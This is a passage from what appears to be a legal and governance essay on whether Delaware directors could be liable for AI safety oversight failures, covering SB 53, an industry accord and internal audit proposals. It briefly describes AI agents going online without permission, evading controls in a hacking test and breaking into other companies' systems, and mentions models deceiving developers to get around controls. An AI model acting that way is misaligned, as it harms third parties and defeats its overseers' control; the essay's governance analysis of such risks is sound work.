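Lawyers at Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that, as of May 2026, the Delaware courts had issued no final decision applying the oversight duty to a failure of AI governance. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, expect judges to apply the established principles. Those principles treat most decisions about how much danger to accept as business risk, though a safety statute could change that.

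Suppose a Delaware company's published framework commits it to stopping any internal test in which AI agents reach the internet without permission. In March an engineer reports through the company's anonymous channel that agents keep going online without permission and that managers have let the tests continue. The directors read the report in their quarterly papers, discuss it briefly and take no action. In July the agents break into another company's systems.

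SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, so continuing the tests breaks positive law, which directors may not knowingly allow. Without the statute, the directors would probably not be liable, because the tests would be an ordinary business risk.

A plaintiff must next show that the directors knew of a specific violation. The directors learned from the engineer's report what was happening, and from the framework that it was forbidden. Marriott's shareholders could not show such knowledge, and neither could Boeing's in 2026. Directors who know about a continuing violation and do nothing act in bad faith, and a corporate charter cannot excuse bad faith.

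Only California's attorney general can collect the statutory penalty, but shareholders could bring a derivative suit because they would be suing over the directors' duty to the company, with the violation as evidence. Causation also becomes easier to prove because, as Arlen argued about cybersecurity, directors who discover lawbreaking have to stop it. The shareholders would still have to show that stopping the tests would have prevented the company's loss.

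SB 53 also creates the kind of legal violation that Arlen had to look for in fraud law. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A board that knew of such a statement and let it stand would be exposed to liability even if the safety work itself broke no rule.

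The accord creates no such duty by itself, but it could help a plaintiff. Directors whose chief executive signed it would struggle to deny that model safety is a mission-critical risk, and the plaintiff could use the committee's papers to prove what they knew. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, a company without a working committee would be violating the law as well as its pledge.

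### Where the claim would still fail

Most real cases would be less clear than this example, partly because the warning may not have reached the directors. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face intrusion. If those concerns reached only executives, an oversight claim would face the same problem as the one against SolarWinds's directors. A class action over the intrusion alleges that OpenAI broke a California law on unauthorized computer access. It may be easier to win because it is against the company rather than its directors.

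Developers also write their own frameworks. It is hard to show that a company has violated a promise to "consider appropriate measures" when agents escape, and a company can revise a firmer promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. California requires companies to follow what they publish, which gives their lawyers a reason to recommend publishing less. Competition for cautious customers might lead companies to publish more, but customers don't see internal tests.

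The legal definitions exclude many early warnings. SB 53's reportable incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents evaded controls during a test of hacking, and whether that counts as a reportable incident is debatable.

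Even if the directors knew of a violation, managers could report that repairs were under way. Such reports helped Boeing's directors win dismissal in 2026. This defence would be stronger for AI systems because they are opaque. Bongiorno and colleagues note that it can be difficult to understand why a model behaves as it does, which makes it harder to monitor the model and to diagnose the cause of an incident. Directors could plausibly answer that they did not know a repair had failed because nobody could tell whether it had worked.

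Shareholders will also find it harder to prove their case, because a 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporate law limits most of their inspections to formal materials such as minutes and board papers. In the first Boeing case, a director's email helped show that the board knew what it should have been doing. When lawyers keep minutes about AI short, they will now withhold a larger share of the evidence that shareholders can obtain.

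SpaceX presents a different obstacle because it moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a threshold the company sets, up to 3% of its shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion of shares.

Finally, any damages go to the company and depend on what the company lost. A $1 million penalty would not cover the cost of the lawsuit. The case would be worth bringing only if the company lost much more, such as by losing important customers. People outside the company could suffer serious harm without the company losing that much. The public cannot sue directors for breaching this duty, even at a public benefit corporation.

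### The proposal for internal audit

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett recommended a remedy that does not depend on lawsuits. A permanent team would evaluate a developer's risk management and report directly to the board, independently of senior management. The team would examine whether the people who test models have adequate methods, whether managers respond to the results, and whether reports to the board are accurate. It would not usually test models itself. Schuett also suggested that whistleblowers could bring concerns to the team.

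The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and most large companies have one regardless of where they are listed. Many of these teams began by checking accounts and financial controls, so giving them responsibility for AI would require recruiting people who understand training runs and evaluations. Those people are scarce, and AI developers can offer them more money and more interesting work elsewhere in the company.

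The accord comes close to adopting Schuett's proposal. Under the accord, an internal team would check the controls, and a board committee would receive the team's findings. But it does not specify whether the team answers to that committee or to the executives. A good audit team needs a leader whom the directors appoint and pay, and whom they can protect from dismissal. Otherwise the auditor may soften a finding that would displease management.

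Marriott is a useful test of the proposal because its internal auditors warned the audit committee about weak security in February 2017, but the directors still accepted a slow repair. Requiring the auditors to test the repair within a set time would have added only a little to their work.

External auditors add a second opinion but have a stronger commercial reason to be agreeable. PwC had approved Facebook's privacy controls despite the Cambridge Analytica transfer. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for hiring and paying their financial auditors. It also barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord has no equivalent protections. Desai gives the example of an assessor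 that helped design the controls it now reviews, or that accepts too narrow a scope.

Board committees can adopt the first two protections without a law. They can choose the auditor, agree on the scope and insist on meeting the auditor without executives present. Inspecting auditors is harder to arrange privately. There is no agreed standard yet for a good audit of a frontier model, and a licensing system that kept auditors to today's methods might do harm. For now, publishing the scope and main findings of each audit would let other researchers criticize it.

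### Effects on the six causes

The accord and internal audit do the most to counter filtered information. They are less useful in an emergency, because auditors usually follow a plan agreed months ahead. OpenAI's agents went from bringing down an internal service to breaking into Hugging Face in under two weeks. Directors would need a separate rule, like Boeing's, that requires urgent incidents to be reported to the board, since California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline are for reporting to the state.

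Neither measure requires anyone on the board committee to understand AI. An auditor can explain a finding, but the interviews about cybersecurity suggest that non-experts may not know which audit to order or what to ask next. The danger of box-ticking is greatest here. A committee could satisfy the accord by recording that it discussed three reassuring reports, even if each author had assumed that one of the others examined the difficult part. Asking auditors to list what they did not test is one partial safeguard.

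A dedicated committee gives directors more time for AI safety, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the accord may only add another report to a crowded agenda at companies where the audit committee handles AI along with accounts, cybersecurity and regulation.

None of the American measures does much about skewed incentives. A $1 million fine is trivial to a company with billions in revenue, and it stays the same whether a violation risks fifty deaths or a million. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of revenue is more serious, at $12 billion for a company with revenue of $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's size. That could change a board's decision about an expensive safeguard, but only if regulators are willing to impose a fine near the maximum before a disaster.

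Reporting laws may help most with the lack of a measurable base rate. California must publish anonymized summaries of critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and the White House task force is building a system to receive early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. With enough reports, a director could ask how often a given kind of failure had led to something worse, instead of relying on one company's years without a serious incident. However, California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident will leave out most near misses, which would be the best events for estimating that rate. The companies could share near misses voluntarily through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that will handle their communication with the task force, according to Faisal.

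Directors would defer less to the chief executive if an auditor gave them an independent reason to disagree. They can challenge a popular leader more easily with an auditor's finding than with their own unease, which was most of what OpenAI's board offered the public in 2023. At Meta and SpaceX, however, the chief executive can replace the directors who would receive the finding.
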